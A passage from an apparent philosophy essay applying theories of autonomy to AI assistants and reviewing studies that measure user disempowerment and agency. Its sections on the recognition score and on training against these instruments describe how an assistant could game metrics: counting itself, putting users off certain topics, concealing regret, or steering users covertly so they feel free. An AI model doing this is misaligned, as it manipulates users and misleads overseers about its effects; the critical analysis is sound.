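This suggests a practical test in which she dismisses the assistant for a week once a year. If she can find her records, pay her bills and hire a different assistant, her reliance on it takes little power from her. An assistant that maximized P with itself in the count would keep its records in a form she could take elsewhere, whereas a company that wants to keep its customers would choose the opposite.

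### Holding oneself answerable

Andrea Westlund doubts that a subordinate position by itself deprives a person of self-government. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept their social and personal subordination. Only one of them is ready to consider other people's criticisms and respond to them, even if they never persuade her. On Westlund's account, only this woman is autonomous, because an autonomous person is disposed to hold herself answerable for the commitments that guide her actions.

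This disposition differs from skill in argument. Christman suggested that it might just be an ability to sift reasons. Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, answers that a deeply deferential person may be quite able to examine objections and construct replies, but she doesn't expect herself to do so. When someone challenges her, she hears the challenge as addressed through her to the person she defers to.

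An assistant might therefore ask the Deferential Wife why she is turning down the job and, if she says that her husband would rather stay, why that settles the matter. If she replies that the assistant would have to ask him, she is showing what Westlund calls deep deference. She might instead say that she believes a marriage needs one person to lead, that she knows many people find this strange, and that she has wondered about it herself, in which case her deference doesn't count against her autonomy.

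The score could be the share of her guiding commitments for which she holds herself answerable:

A = (commitments she holds herself answerable for) / (all her guiding commitments).

On Westlund's account, a commitment that nobody has ever questioned can still be autonomous, because what matters is how the person would respond if questioned. She thinks most people have some deeply held values that have never been questioned. An assistant would then have no reason to cross-examine a user about values the user would be willing to discuss, but it would have reason to engage her on commitments she treats as closed to question, or to find other people who will.

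Answerability is hard to measure because a person can give reasons without taking responsibility for giving them. Suppose a woman's sister writes to ask why she has stopped visiting. The woman passes the message to an AI assistant and sends the answer it writes. Her sister receives an excellent justification, but the woman has treated the question as the assistant's to answer. If she does this regularly, she has become deeply deferential to the assistant in the way Westlund describes.

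Supplying her with arguments creates a different problem. Westlund holds that answerability requires enough humility to be open to finding that one can't defend a commitment, and that too much confidence can undermine answerability. An assistant that gave its user a rebuttal to every criticism would make her less answerable, even though she would sound more so. A better assistant would sometimes tell her that a criticism is good and that it doesn't know of a reply.

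Paul Benson broadly agrees with Westlund but doubts that her condition is as neutral as she claims. He argues in *Commentaries on Catriona Mackenzie and Jacqui Poltera* (Benson, Christman and colleagues, 2011) that anyone who holds herself answerable must have some idea of which challenges deserve an answer, and people disagree about that. Westlund replies that these norms are open to dispute, and that a person can be answerable without endorsing answerability as an ideal. That seems enough to keep the definition neutral, but an assistant still needs a standard for which challenges deserve an answer before it can score anyone. It shouldn't lower a woman's score for ignoring a stranger on a train who demands to know why she has no children, but perhaps it should if she ignores her sister's question about the visits.

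By the same standard, she may not owe the assistant an answer. Her sister has a claim on her because they share a childhood and an ageing mother, and the broken visits affect them both. The assistant loses nothing if she refuses to explain herself. She may reasonably treat its questions as exercises, and answer them more freely and less seriously than she would answer someone she could hurt. An assistant that maximizes A therefore has reason to send her to other people and to limit itself to helping her prepare.

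Some philosophers think Westlund's condition is too weak. Benson's student could defend her beauty routine to anyone who asked, and so would meet it. Natalie Stoljar argues in *Answerability* (2018) that the disposition may be enough for moral responsibility but isn't enough for autonomy. Westlund accepts that some people who hold oppressive values will meet her condition. She replies that people who answer for such values remain open to rethinking them, unlike people who hold the same values but don't answer for them.

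### Being treated as someone who decides

Other accounts emphasize how a person is treated. Catriona Mackenzie holds that a self-governing person regards herself as able and entitled to speak for herself, and that she can sustain this attitude only if others recognize her in the same way. Joel Anderson goes further, treating autonomy more as a standing that others grant than as a property a person has. Someone with this standing can expect others to leave certain decisions to her.

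Ji-Young Lee thinks that ascribing autonomy to people is a valuable practice, but notes that outsiders' judgments about a person's autonomy can conflict with her own experience of it. *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription* (Lee 2022) argues that a dialogical account helps to deal with such conflicts. Elizabeth Ben-Ishai similarly proposes that treating sex workers as autonomous, whatever their present capacities, may help them become autonomous.

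A designer could score recognition as the share of people with a say in someone's life who treat that person as the decision-maker. Suppose five people have a say in an elderly woman's life. Her doctor and her bank manager talk to her son even when she is in the room, and the other three talk to her, so she scores 0.6. An assistant could help her write to the doctor before her next appointment and ask him to put his questions to her. If he does, her score rises to 0.8.

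The assistant could also add itself to the list. It always addresses her, never her son, so the list would have six people and her score would rise to 4/6, or about 0.67, without anyone treating her differently. Adding several personas would raise the score further. This would be cheating even if the assistant's respect were sincere. On Anderson's view, the standing matters because it determines what others may do and must refrain from doing. The assistant's recognition determines only what the assistant does, so the doctor would still talk to her son.

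Recognition can conflict with the other targets. An assistant that refuses a woman's requests because her choices fail a substantive account's content test treats her as someone who doesn't decide for herself. This raises the substantive score but lowers the recognition score.

### Lydia's two bad options

In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader argues that accounts like Oshana's lead to bad advice for the people they are meant to help. Her example is Lydia, an attorney and woman of color who straightens her hair, keeps to a certain body shape, buys expensive clothes and asserts herself only indirectly, so that her colleagues will find her competent and pleasant. Complying brings her better cases and promotions, but may reinforce the expectation that women like her must do all this. If she refuses, she will probably lose those rewards.

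Khader's objection concerns autonomy as an ideal of character, something for Lydia to live up to. If the conditions of autonomy are the opportunities that count in Lydia's own world, such as professional success, then living up to the ideal means complying, and so subordinating herself. If they are the conditions of a society of equals, it means acting as though she already lived in one, and she suffers for it. Khader considers the reply that social change requires sacrifice, and answers that victims of oppression shouldn't be the ones who have to make their lives even worse.

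Part of the problem disappears when the account sets a target for an AI rather than an ideal for Lydia to live up to. P depends on whether she could refuse the firm without losing her position, so refusing and losing it would not raise P. The assistant would therefore have no reason to urge her to be brave. Khader observes that an account which requires only that certain options be present specifies what people's circumstances should be like, but not what people should do. That is a defect in an ideal of character, but in a target for an AI it directs the assistant's efforts toward the firm.

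Advising Lydia to comply is harder to avoid. Promotion brings money, which gives her power over her home, travel and time, so an assistant serving only her would help her choose the clothes and soften her emails. But if it gave every woman at the firm the same advice, it would strengthen the expectation that they all comply, even though each would gain a little power.

Khader notes that changing a norm usually takes collective action. An assistant that many of the women used could help with this in a way a private adviser can't. It could ask each of them, with her consent and without naming anyone, whether she would stop following the norm if most of the others did, and tell them all if enough said yes, so that no one would have to go first. But the company running the assistant would then know which employees were discontented, and their firm might be its customer.

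### Who loses protection from interference

Khader's other objection is about paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good. People usually object to paternalism on the grounds that it violates autonomy. If autonomy consists partly in having power and options, people who have little of either are by definition less autonomous, and so have less protection against others who want to decide for them.

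If a designer lets the assistant override a user only when P is below 0.5, the assistant could overrule the married woman in the table, who scores 0.44, but not her husband, who might score 0.9. Each time the assistant overrules her, she controls less, so her score falls and the case for overruling her gets stronger.

Oshana accepts some of this, writing that "strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed" to preserve a competent person's autonomy. She also replies that social conditions, not concepts, diminish people's autonomy. Khader answers that when several conceptions are reasonable, we should consider what would happen if people adopted each one. Khader is clearly right about AI, because the designer writes the concept into the system, and a concept that scored people's autonomy differently would expose different people to interference.

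Defenders of constitutive accounts also try to base protection against paternalism on values other than autonomy. Mackenzie appeals to rationality, Stoljar to harm, and Oshana at some points to freedom from interference. Khader objects that this looks ad hoc, because liberals usually value these things for the sake of autonomy.

This is a reasonable objection to a theory, but a designer can accommodate it by having the assistant increase P while forbidding it to override any competent adult, whatever her P. Jules Holroyd stresses that autonomy helps to justify people's entitlement to have their decisions taken seriously, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites her work in suggesting that a minimal conception may suit questions about paternalism. The designer would then use a demanding standard to decide what to improve and a minimal one to decide whom not to override. Khader asks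 what anyone gains by calling power and options "autonomy" when we already have the word "opportunity". For this purpose it gains us nothing, and calling the target "power" might prevent the confusion she fears.

Stoljar says her account calls only for giving women the freedom to act against oppressive norms, not for making them use it. Khader replies that compulsion is sometimes the best way to secure an opportunity. People have the best chance of avoiding rubella when vaccination is compulsory, and Clare Chambers defends a ban on breast implants partly because it would free women from the expectation of large breasts. An AI assistant that valued only people's opportunities, and not whether they used them, could therefore still favor bans.

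The other problem is that if a designer adds a person's power to her inner self-government, a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. Suppose Lydia has come to enjoy dressing up for work. The assistant persuades the firm to impose a plain dress code, which adds 0.2 to her power and takes 0.1 from her ability to live as she likes. The total rises by 0.1, even though she has lost something she cared about. Mackenzie keeps the elements of autonomy separate, but Khader points out that someone must still say how much each one counts.

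### Joining a convent

Suppose a woman of thirty decides, after years of thought, to enter a convent. She will give away her savings, own nothing, and go where her superior sends her. Her score under P drops close to zero on the day she takes her vows, so an assistant maximizing P would try to stop her.

Oshana's account may be more forgiving than this suggests. Khader reports that Oshana compares two women who endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological processes, and counts one as more autonomous because only she lives in a society that allows her to leave. The nun can also leave, and if she could then find work and somewhere to live, she still has some power over her life. But her degree of autonomy depends on how easily she could leave, so the assistant would advise her to keep a bank account and rent out her old flat. To her, doing this might mean that she hadn't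 really joined.

Oshana's example of a released prisoner shows the same feature in the opposite case. He would rather go back to prison, but on Oshana's account he is autonomous as long as he is free and competent, whatever he wants. An assistant maximizing P would not try to change his wish, but it would work to keep him out of prison.

Christman objects that Oshana's account builds in an ideal of equality that reasonable people may reject. He fears that principles of justice based on it would keep people who don't accept equal relations from taking part on equal terms. The nun, for example, would be told that her considered vocation is a loss of self-government. Diana Meyers adds that some people thrive on resisting the norms around them. Someone who spends her life fighting an oppressive regime may have very little power and still seem to govern herself as fully as anyone.

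Westlund's account handles the convent better. If the woman can hear her brother's objections and feels that she owes him a reply, her score is high before and after her vows. An assistant maximizing A would leave her savings alone and might suggest that she talk to him, and to someone who has left the order, before she decides. The assistant would also have no grounds to object to a convent that punished people for leaving, as long as the woman still held herself answerable.

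### Other people's lives

A target that changes a person's circumstances also affects the people who share those circumstances. Friedman cites Gauguin leaving his family as an example of what people have admired as autonomy, though his work depended on their support. An assistant maximizing Gauguin's power would count his wife's unpaid work as one of his resources. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, Nora also leaves her family, though her husband tells her that she is a wife and mother before all else. An assistant maximizing P would help both Gauguin and Nora leave, and would give no weight to their children.

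Adding up the scores of everyone affected doesn't solve this, because one person can hold some kinds of power only if another doesn't. Suppose a husband and wife disagree about their daughter's school. If p measures whether a person could settle the matter alone, the wife can have 1 only if her husband has 0, and an assistant serving each parent would push that parent toward sole custody. If p measures whether a person could block a choice they object to, both parents can have 1. That is a better measure for shared decisions, but if both parents use their vetoes, their daughter is left without a school.

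People who lose power may also retaliate. If Taliban Woman's assistant finds her a way to earn money in secret, her P rises a little, but so does her risk of the punishment Oshana describes. If the designer subtracts expected punishment from the score, the assistant might advise her not to earn money at all. That would be prudent, since the assistant can't change the regime, but the regime would face one less challenge.

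An assistant's help can affect people it has never dealt with. Narayan describes women who veil partly because their income comes from a shrine whose appeal to visitors depends on the women's visible purity. If an assistant helped one woman's daughters go unveiled and word spread, her neighbors might lose their livelihood. Khader advises consulting the people a change would affect, because they often see harms that outsiders miss. An assistant with one user can consult only her, and she may not know what her neighbors stand to lose.

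## How studies of AI users measure autonomy

The scores in the preceding sections are invented, but researchers have begun to publish real ones. As late as 2024, people working on AI ethics had several measures of fairness but none that showed whether one design was better for users' autonomy than another. Several measures of autonomy now exist, and their designers all had to choose an account of autonomy to decide what to count.

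### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

The first large study of real conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes mainly from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Who's in Charge?* defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or lead her, without her noticing, to think that economic needs should outweigh the environment. Or she might know what she thinks but run short of time and let the AI draft a public comment that doesn't reflect her view.

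The first part of the definition belongs with reasons-responsiveness, because someone who is wrong about the forest can't respond to the reasons it gives her. It covers only facts, which fits Killmister's view rather than Knutzen's on whether false values matter. The second part is historical. The problem with the woman's new opinion is how she acquired it, which Christman and Mele would ask about. The third part is an endorsement condition, closest to Watson's because it compares her actions with her values.

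Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean lasting principles, not passing preferences. They think that people must discover their values for themselves, and that even a well-meaning AI risks disempowering its users if it substitutes its own values for theirs. The definition is therefore content-neutral, and JoJo, the dictator's son, could satisfy it.

The researchers could seldom tell from a chat log what someone's authentic values were, so they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to the potential a doctor has. Because a doctor controls prescriptions and shapes what patients believe about their health, the potential exists even if the doctor never abuses it.

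The study used about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these from "none" to "severe" on three scales, for their potential to distort a user's view of reality, her value judgments and her actions. A rating on the first scale is severe when, for example, the AI confirms a delusion, on the second when the user systematically hands her moral judgment to the AI, and on the third when she hands over many decisions in several areas of life.

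These ratings reflect a different account of autonomy from the definition. The definition concerns whether a judgment is authentic, but the scale mostly measures whether the user got it from the AI. A woman who asks forty times whether she is a good person gets a severe rating, even if every answer matches what she would have concluded alone. This is closer to Govier's concern with self-trust. An AI that only agrees with value judgments the user already holds is rated as causing no distortion of them, so Benson's student could receive repeated praise for her beauty routine without affecting that rating.

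Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer still, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

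The researchers also looked for signs that this potential had been realised, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018 per cent. Some users regretted sending a partner or relative a message that the AI had drafted, and made remarks like "it wasn't me".

They found no actual distortion of value judgments in the 1.5 million conversations. This is weak evidence that it is rare, as they acknowledge. The method could detect it only if the user recognized what had happened and said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values an AI has shifted will usually judge the shift by her new values. They also had no confirmed example to test the classifier on. They do report an approval rate for this kind of distortion in a separate set of conversations that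 users had rated, so the classifier must have flagged some cases there.

The severity ratings are rough. One person labelled 50 conversations on all seven of the study's scales, which include four for risk factors such as emotional attachment. Opus's ratings matched that person's exactly 74 per cent of the time and were within one level 96 per cent of the time. On a four-level scale, a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, which *Autonomy Is Not Friction* objects to.

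### Deference, lost skills and an unhelpful world

Sharma and colleagues deliberately exclude several things from their definition, including deference as such. Children defer to their parents, and some adults choose relationships in which they give up authority, so deference counts as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions against one's values. Frankfurt could accept this, because a person can approve of her wish to defer as she can of any other motive. Oshana could not, because under this definition the contented slave in her example need not count as disempowered. Garnett would still see the deferential person as living under another's rule, and Westlund would ask whether she is ready to answer for her deference.

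Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment either, unless the person needs the skill to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them. The study gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. Meyers, who sees autonomy as a set of skills, would probably not object to that loss. But the definition concerns outcomes, not capacities, so a man who can't work out what he wants without an AI has lost nothing if the AI always gets it right. Meyers would say he has lost a large part of his autonomy. The study records dependence on the AI only as something that makes disempowerment more likely. Oshana would also worry about the navigation system if one company could switch it off.

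The definition also leaves out cases where the world doesn't fit a person's values. Someone who values lasting friendships, understands the people around her and puts effort into them can still be lonely because her friends move away. Sharma and colleagues don't count her as disempowered, and they say that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation. By that standard, Raz's man in the pit is also empowered, provided he knows that he is in a pit and makes his few trivial choices as he wishes. Raz and Brison would object to this conclusion, while Christman, who doesn't make options part of autonomy, could accept it.

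This exclusion has a practical reason, which is that privacy rules limited the study to single transcripts, and these rarely show what options someone has. But an assistant can narrow those options itself. If it mentions only three of forty courses to a school-leaver, she may believe only true things about those three and pick the one that best fits her values, and the study would have little reason to flag her conversation.

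### What users approve of

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users had evidently adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when users had made judgments or taken actions against their own values, probably because the researchers identified many of those cases by the user's regret.

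An endorsement score taken at the end of a chat would therefore have counted many of these conversations as good for autonomy. But users gave thumbs ratings to whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated other replies. Moderate and severe potential also became more common over the period, and the researchers can't say whether the models or the users changed, or whether different users began leaving ratings.

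Such ratings matter because developers have used them to train preference models, which predict the reply people would prefer and supply the reward when an assistant is trained. To test whether a preference model rewards disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues generated 3,600 conversations, kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then took the reply scored highest by a preference model trained on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, from larger and larger samples. If the model rewarded disempowerment, the share of disempowering replies among those selected would have risen with sample size. The share hardly changed, so this preference model did little to encourage or discourage such replies.

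The prompts were artificial, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which replies were disempowering. Its judgments were noisy. It sometimes judged two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

### Six behaviors of an assistant

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scores the assistant rather than the user. It defines human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in their environment, and tests six behaviors drawn from theories of agency. For each behavior, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 imaginary user messages, and the researchers kept 500 after filtering. Another model, o3, graded the replies, starting from ten points and deducting for faults. The table gives the average score for each behavior across 25 models released between February 2024 and August 2025, beside the account of autonomy that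 the behavior most resembles.

| Behavior | What earns a high score | Closest account | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for the crucial fact the user left out | Endorsement: doing what she really wants | 24.2 |
| Avoid value manipulation | Following her unusual value, even at a cost | Endorsement, content-neutral | 42.1 |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out the one false claim in a paragraph | Reasons-responsiveness | 39.6 |
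| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major decision to her | Not living under another's direction (Garnett) | 39.2 |
| Encourage learning | Guiding her to an answer without giving it | Skills (Meyers) | 33.5 |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to be her partner, friend or adviser | Causal relational accounts | 33.0 |

In one test of value manipulation, a man believes that he must never travel more than five miles from his childhood home. He is offered his dream job 1,200 miles away, for $50,000 more than he earns now. An assistant scores well if it helps him act on his conviction and badly if it steers him toward the job. This is about as content-neutral as a test can be. But the test uses strange and harmless values, such as a devotion to certain colors or numbers, partly so that the models' safety filters wouldn't interfere. It leaves out the kind of values philosophers argue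 over, so the scores are little evidence of how an assistant would treat a woman who wants to give up a job for her husband.

In the tests of important decisions, a user under strain asks the assistant to decide for her and says she will probably follow its recommendation. The assistant loses points if it decides. Valdman would object that she may lose nothing of value by handing the decision over. The test of social boundaries also makes a disputable assumption, that a relationship with an AI is not one of the relationships that, according to Baier and Nedelsky, make people autonomous. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that opinions on this may change as the models do.

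None of the 25 models averaged more than 55 per cent across the six behaviors. Anthropic's models did best overall and worst on value manipulation. Its Claude 3.5 models scored between 89 and 94 per cent on social boundaries, while the two Claude 4 models scored 13 and 24 per cent. The overall figure weights the six behaviors equally and can obscure a drop like this.

Sturgeon and colleagues have since tested nine models from 2026 on a sample of 600 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.9 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.3, while the other seven ranged from 30.9 to 44.2. Every model scored higher overall, by between 6.5 and 21.1 points, when given a short standing instruction to support the user's autonomy than when told to answer directly without follow-up questions. The largest gain, averaging 30.1 points, was in leaving important decisions to the user. The autonomy instruction named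 three of the behaviors being tested, so part of the gain shows only that the models follow instructions.

People disagree about what supports agency. When 468 crowdworkers rated 900 of the replies, each person's ratings agreed only weakly with the average of the others, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The model o3 agreed better with the human average, at 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues take this to support using o3 as the grader. The result shows that o3 is closer to the average than a typical rater is, but not that the average is the right standard.

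### Questionnaires about feeling free

Psychologists have measured autonomy for much longer, by asking people about it. Their main framework is Ryan and Deci's self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness to others. Ryan and Deci define autonomy as the experience of acting from one's own values and choices and not from outside control. *LifeSide* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, bases its autonomy score on this definition.

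A questionnaire built on this definition measures something close to endorsement, because a person's score depends only on her own report, not on what she is doing or how she came to want it. A willing addict would say that his drug-taking is his own, and an unwilling addict would say that something drives him to it, so the willing addict would score as more autonomous, as Frankfurt's followers would also judge him. Someone who had been hypnotized into wanting something, and was content with it, would also get the highest score.

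The questionnaire measures endorsement only imperfectly, because it records an experience and endorsement is an attitude. A woman who sits up all night with her sick mother may fully approve of what she is doing and still report that she had no choice. A wanton, in Frankfurt's sense, may feel completely free because she never considers whether she approves of what she does.

*Supporting Human Autonomy in AI Systems* uses this research in METUX, a framework for judging technology, and applies the framework to a video recommender. It proposes examining autonomy in six spheres of a person's experience with a technology, because a technology can support autonomy in one sphere and undermine it in another. For example, someone may feel that she freely chose each of nine videos, then feel the next morning that she hadn't really chosen how to spend the evening.

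TENS-Life, a questionnaire associated with METUX, scores support for each need and frustration of it separately, from 1 to 7. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) used it to compare four models as advisers. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest score for support minus frustration, averaging 4.16 across the three needs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was close behind at 4.14. Mistral-Medium scored worst on every need. But the people seeking help were simulated, so at best the scores predict what a real person would report.

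*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) applied the same theory quite differently. It interpreted Reddit posts about talking to AI, and linked autonomy to reflection on moral, existential or spiritual questions. On that reading, a woman who spends a troubled month examining her faith with a chatbot is meeting her need for autonomy, though she might report on a questionnaire that she feels less in charge of her life than before. This reading is closer to Friedman's account of autonomy than to Frankfurt's.

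### Authenticity and agency

Sharma and colleagues cite Prunkl's (2024) distinction between autonomy as authenticity (pursuing goals that are truly one's own) and as agency (the capacity to pursue goals and influence the world). This distinction is useful for checking how much the new instruments cover.

The complaint that autonomy has no measures is out of date. Psychologists already had questionnaires for their own conception of it in 2024, and *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (October 2026) includes several autonomy benchmarks on which models do poorly. Models met 34.4 per cent of the criteria in a test of whether they avoid imposing their own judgment on a user's planning, and 47.1 per cent in a test of whether they give users the context and trade-offs they need to judge for themselves.

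Most of this work concerns authenticity or the way an assistant talks. *HumanAgencyBench* scores replies to single messages and doesn't follow users to see whether they shaped their futures. None of these instruments would show whether a woman has her own bank account or could afford to leave her husband. Measuring that would require facts from outside the conversation, such as who owns the house and the terms of her job. An AI company would have trouble collecting these facts and perhaps shouldn't have them.

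These studies don't settle whether users' values are authentic either. The study of 1.5 million conversations rated potential rather than actual effects on users because a transcript doesn't show what someone truly values. To find out, researchers would have to ask users about their values repeatedly over several months and compare their answers with what the AI had told them.

### Training on the instruments

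Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to optimize for their scores, but others have already trained an assistant on similar ones. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) describes a system trained on a combination of model estimates of autonomy support, dependency risk, coercion risk and supportiveness. The system's gains came mainly from lower estimates of dependency and coercion, while supportiveness stayed about the same. The paper takes this as a sign that the system hadn't just learned to get good scores from the models, and reports that a small human evaluation supported this. The human evaluation is some evidence, but the pattern of gains is not, because a system that had learned which phrases the models rate as coercive would show the same pattern.

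An assistant trained to lower the ratings from *Who's in Charge?* could learn to correct false beliefs and ask users what matters to them, which would be improvements. It could also learn to end every piece of advice with "but you know best". But the easiest way to lower the overall rate is to avoid certain subjects. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 conversations concern relationships and 8 of them get a moderate or severe rating, as do 4.5 of the other 900, which are all about software. The overall rate is 12.5 in 1,000, or 1.25 per cent. If the assistant puts people off so that half the relationship conversations never happen, the rate falls to 8.5 in 950, or about 0.9 per cent, even though the remaining conversations are no better and fifty people have gone elsewhere or talked to nobody.

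Training an assistant to reduce actual distortion would be worse, because the classifier detects it largely from what users say afterward. The assistant would be rewarded whenever a user regretted sending a message it had written but didn't say so.

Training an assistant on *HumanAgencyBench* would reward two behaviours that are hard to reconcile. The man with the five-mile rule is making a major decision, and the test of value manipulation rewards the assistant for going along with his rule. If he added that he was exhausted, didn't trust his own judgment and would do whatever the assistant recommended, the test of important decisions would reward it for refusing to choose. The assistant would probably learn to tell the two cases apart by their wording, since nothing else about his situation has changed. It might also learn to withhold answers too readily, because the user in the learning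 tests always asks for guidance instead of the answer. The assistant is never trained on a user who just wants to know what adjusted R-squared is.

A system trained on self-determination questionnaires would learn to influence people without seeming to. Suppose it estimates that a woman would be happier studying accounting. If it recommends the course and gives its reasons, she may feel pushed and report less autonomy. If it instead mentions accounting twice in passing, asks her what she might enjoy, and puts accounting first in a list of five, she would feel that she had thought of it herself and report more autonomy, although the system had influenced her at least as much and given her less chance to argue. She probably wouldn't notice the influence if she is like the participants in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who could hardly tell when their partner was making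 things up. The designer could show her the conversation a week later and ask again whether the idea was hers, which would bring the questionnaire closer to Christman's test.

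## Five targets applied to one person, and ways to combine them

Some of these instruments already draw on several accounts of autonomy. A designer who doesn't want to rely on any single account might want to do the same, and the case of the Deferential Wife illustrates what that would involve. She has asked her assistant to decline the job in another city and to run the household the way her husband likes it.

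This table shows invented scores that she might receive under five accounts of autonomy a month after the assistant acts. The columns are the earlier scores for approving of her motives (E), accepting those motives after examining their origins (H), recognizing and acting on reasons without the assistant's help (R), passing a content test (C) and having power over her own affairs (P).

| What the assistant does | Endorsement | History | Reasons | Content | Control |
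|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does as she asks | **0.95** | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Prompts her to reflect | 0.70 | **0.85** | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Supplies facts and practice in reasoning | 0.85 | 0.65 | **0.80** | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Declines the self-effacing tasks | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.40 | **0.75** | 0.35 |
| Improves her legal, financial and social position | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | **0.80** |

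### Why each target picks a different action

An assistant maximizing endorsement does as she asks, since she already approves of nearly every motive she acts on. Every other action leaves her with some motive she disapproves of. Learning about the job makes her want the money a little, and seeing old friends makes her want evenings out, and she thinks a wife shouldn't want either. Refusal lowers her endorsement the most, because she spends the month resenting the assistant and working around it, and she doesn't approve of acting from resentment.

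An assistant maximizing the history score prompts her to reflect, which raises the score because she stops acting on some desires that she would reject on examination. The 0.40 in the top row is therefore based on the assumption that she would reject much of her deference if she examined it. If she would endorse it, the score might be 0.9, and the assistant would have no reason to prompt her.

Facts and practice improve reasons-responsiveness the most. She learns what the job pays and how people who return to work later fare, and with practice she gets better at weighing such things on her own. Reflection may help her notice that she has been leaving out her own interests, but she can't learn facts such as the salary that way.

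The content score depends on whether she gives up the job on the grounds that she counts for less than her husband. As with the nursing course, refusing to help works only if the person relies on the assistant. If she writes the letter herself that evening, the score falls from 0.75 to about 0.20. Improving her position would then score higher (0.55), because with her own money and six months to think, she is less likely to turn down the job for his sake.

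Improving her position scores by far the highest on control. If her husband changes his mind, he can't take back a bank account in her name or her knowledge of what the law would give her. The other actions mostly change what she thinks and leave him in control of the household's affairs. Refusing the tasks gets 0.35 only because the firm hasn't had an answer yet, so the offer is still open.

### Averages, weights and worst scores

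The simplest way to combine the accounts is to average them. Other rules use only the lowest score, or multiply the five together.

| What the assistant does | Mean | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does as she asks | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| Prompts her to reflect | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.033 |
| Supplies facts and practice | **0.61** | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| Declines the self-effacing tasks | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.018 |
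| Improves her position | 0.59 | **0.45** | **0.064** |

Averaging picks facts and practice, but only just. Suppose the designer gives control a weight of w and divides the rest equally among the other four scores. Facts and practice average 0.6875 on those four and improving her position averages 0.5375, so the totals are

facts and practice: 0.6875(1 − w) + 0.30w
improving her position: 0.5375(1 − w) + 0.80w.

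They are equal when 0.15(1 − w) = 0.50w, so w is about 0.23. With equal weights, w is 0.20. A designer who thought control slightly more important than the other scores would therefore reverse the choice. It is hard to imagine an argument precise enough to show that the weight should be 0.20 and not 0.25.

Averaging also assumes that the five scales share a unit, so that a gain of 0.1 on one makes up for a loss of 0.1 on another, and nothing in the accounts supports this. One score is a share of motives, another is a probability, and another measures power over a husband, a bank and an employer. Suppose the designer had scored her control after the assistant improved her position at 0.95 instead of 0.80. The five actions would still rank the same by control, yet the mean for improving her position would rise to 0.62, above the mean for facts and practice. The accounts might justify the ranking,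 but the average also depends on the distances between the scores, which the designer made up.

Maximizing the lowest score selects improving her position. This rule seems cautious, because a high score on one account can't hide a very low one on another. But control is the lowest score, alone or tied, for four of the five actions, so the rule works here much like maximizing control. The result also depends on how strict each test is. If the designer made the content test twice as strict, halving every score in that column, the content ranking would stay the same, but the rule would select declining the self-effacing tasks. The lowest score for that action would still be 0.35, while the lowest for improving her position would fall to 0.275. Under this rule, the account with the strictest test tends to determine the choice, whether or not it is the most plausible.

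Multiplying the scores avoids that problem, since halving a column halves all five products and doesn't change their order. But a score of zero on any one account makes the product zero. A nun with no property and no say in where she lives could then score no higher than a prisoner, however thoughtfully she chose her vocation.

Another rule forbids the assistant to do anything that would leave any score lower than if it had done as she asked. This rules out every other action, because they all lower endorsement. Carroll and colleagues' cautious test had a similar problem, since doing nothing always passed it. The result also depends on the baseline. On the morning the offer arrived, before anyone had turned it down, her control might have been 0.30. Measured against that morning, doing as she asks lowers control and every other action still lowers endorsement, so the rule forbids everything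 on the list.

A designer could relax the rule by maximizing one score and setting a minimum for another. If the assistant maximizes control and must keep endorsement at 0.60 or above, it improves her position. If the minimum is 0.70, that action is ruled out, and the assistant supplies facts and practice, which raise control only to 0.30. Kanwal and Tran's proposal has this structure, with separate limits that the designer never adds together. This avoids exchange rates between the scales, but the limits then determine the trade-offs, as the weights did before.

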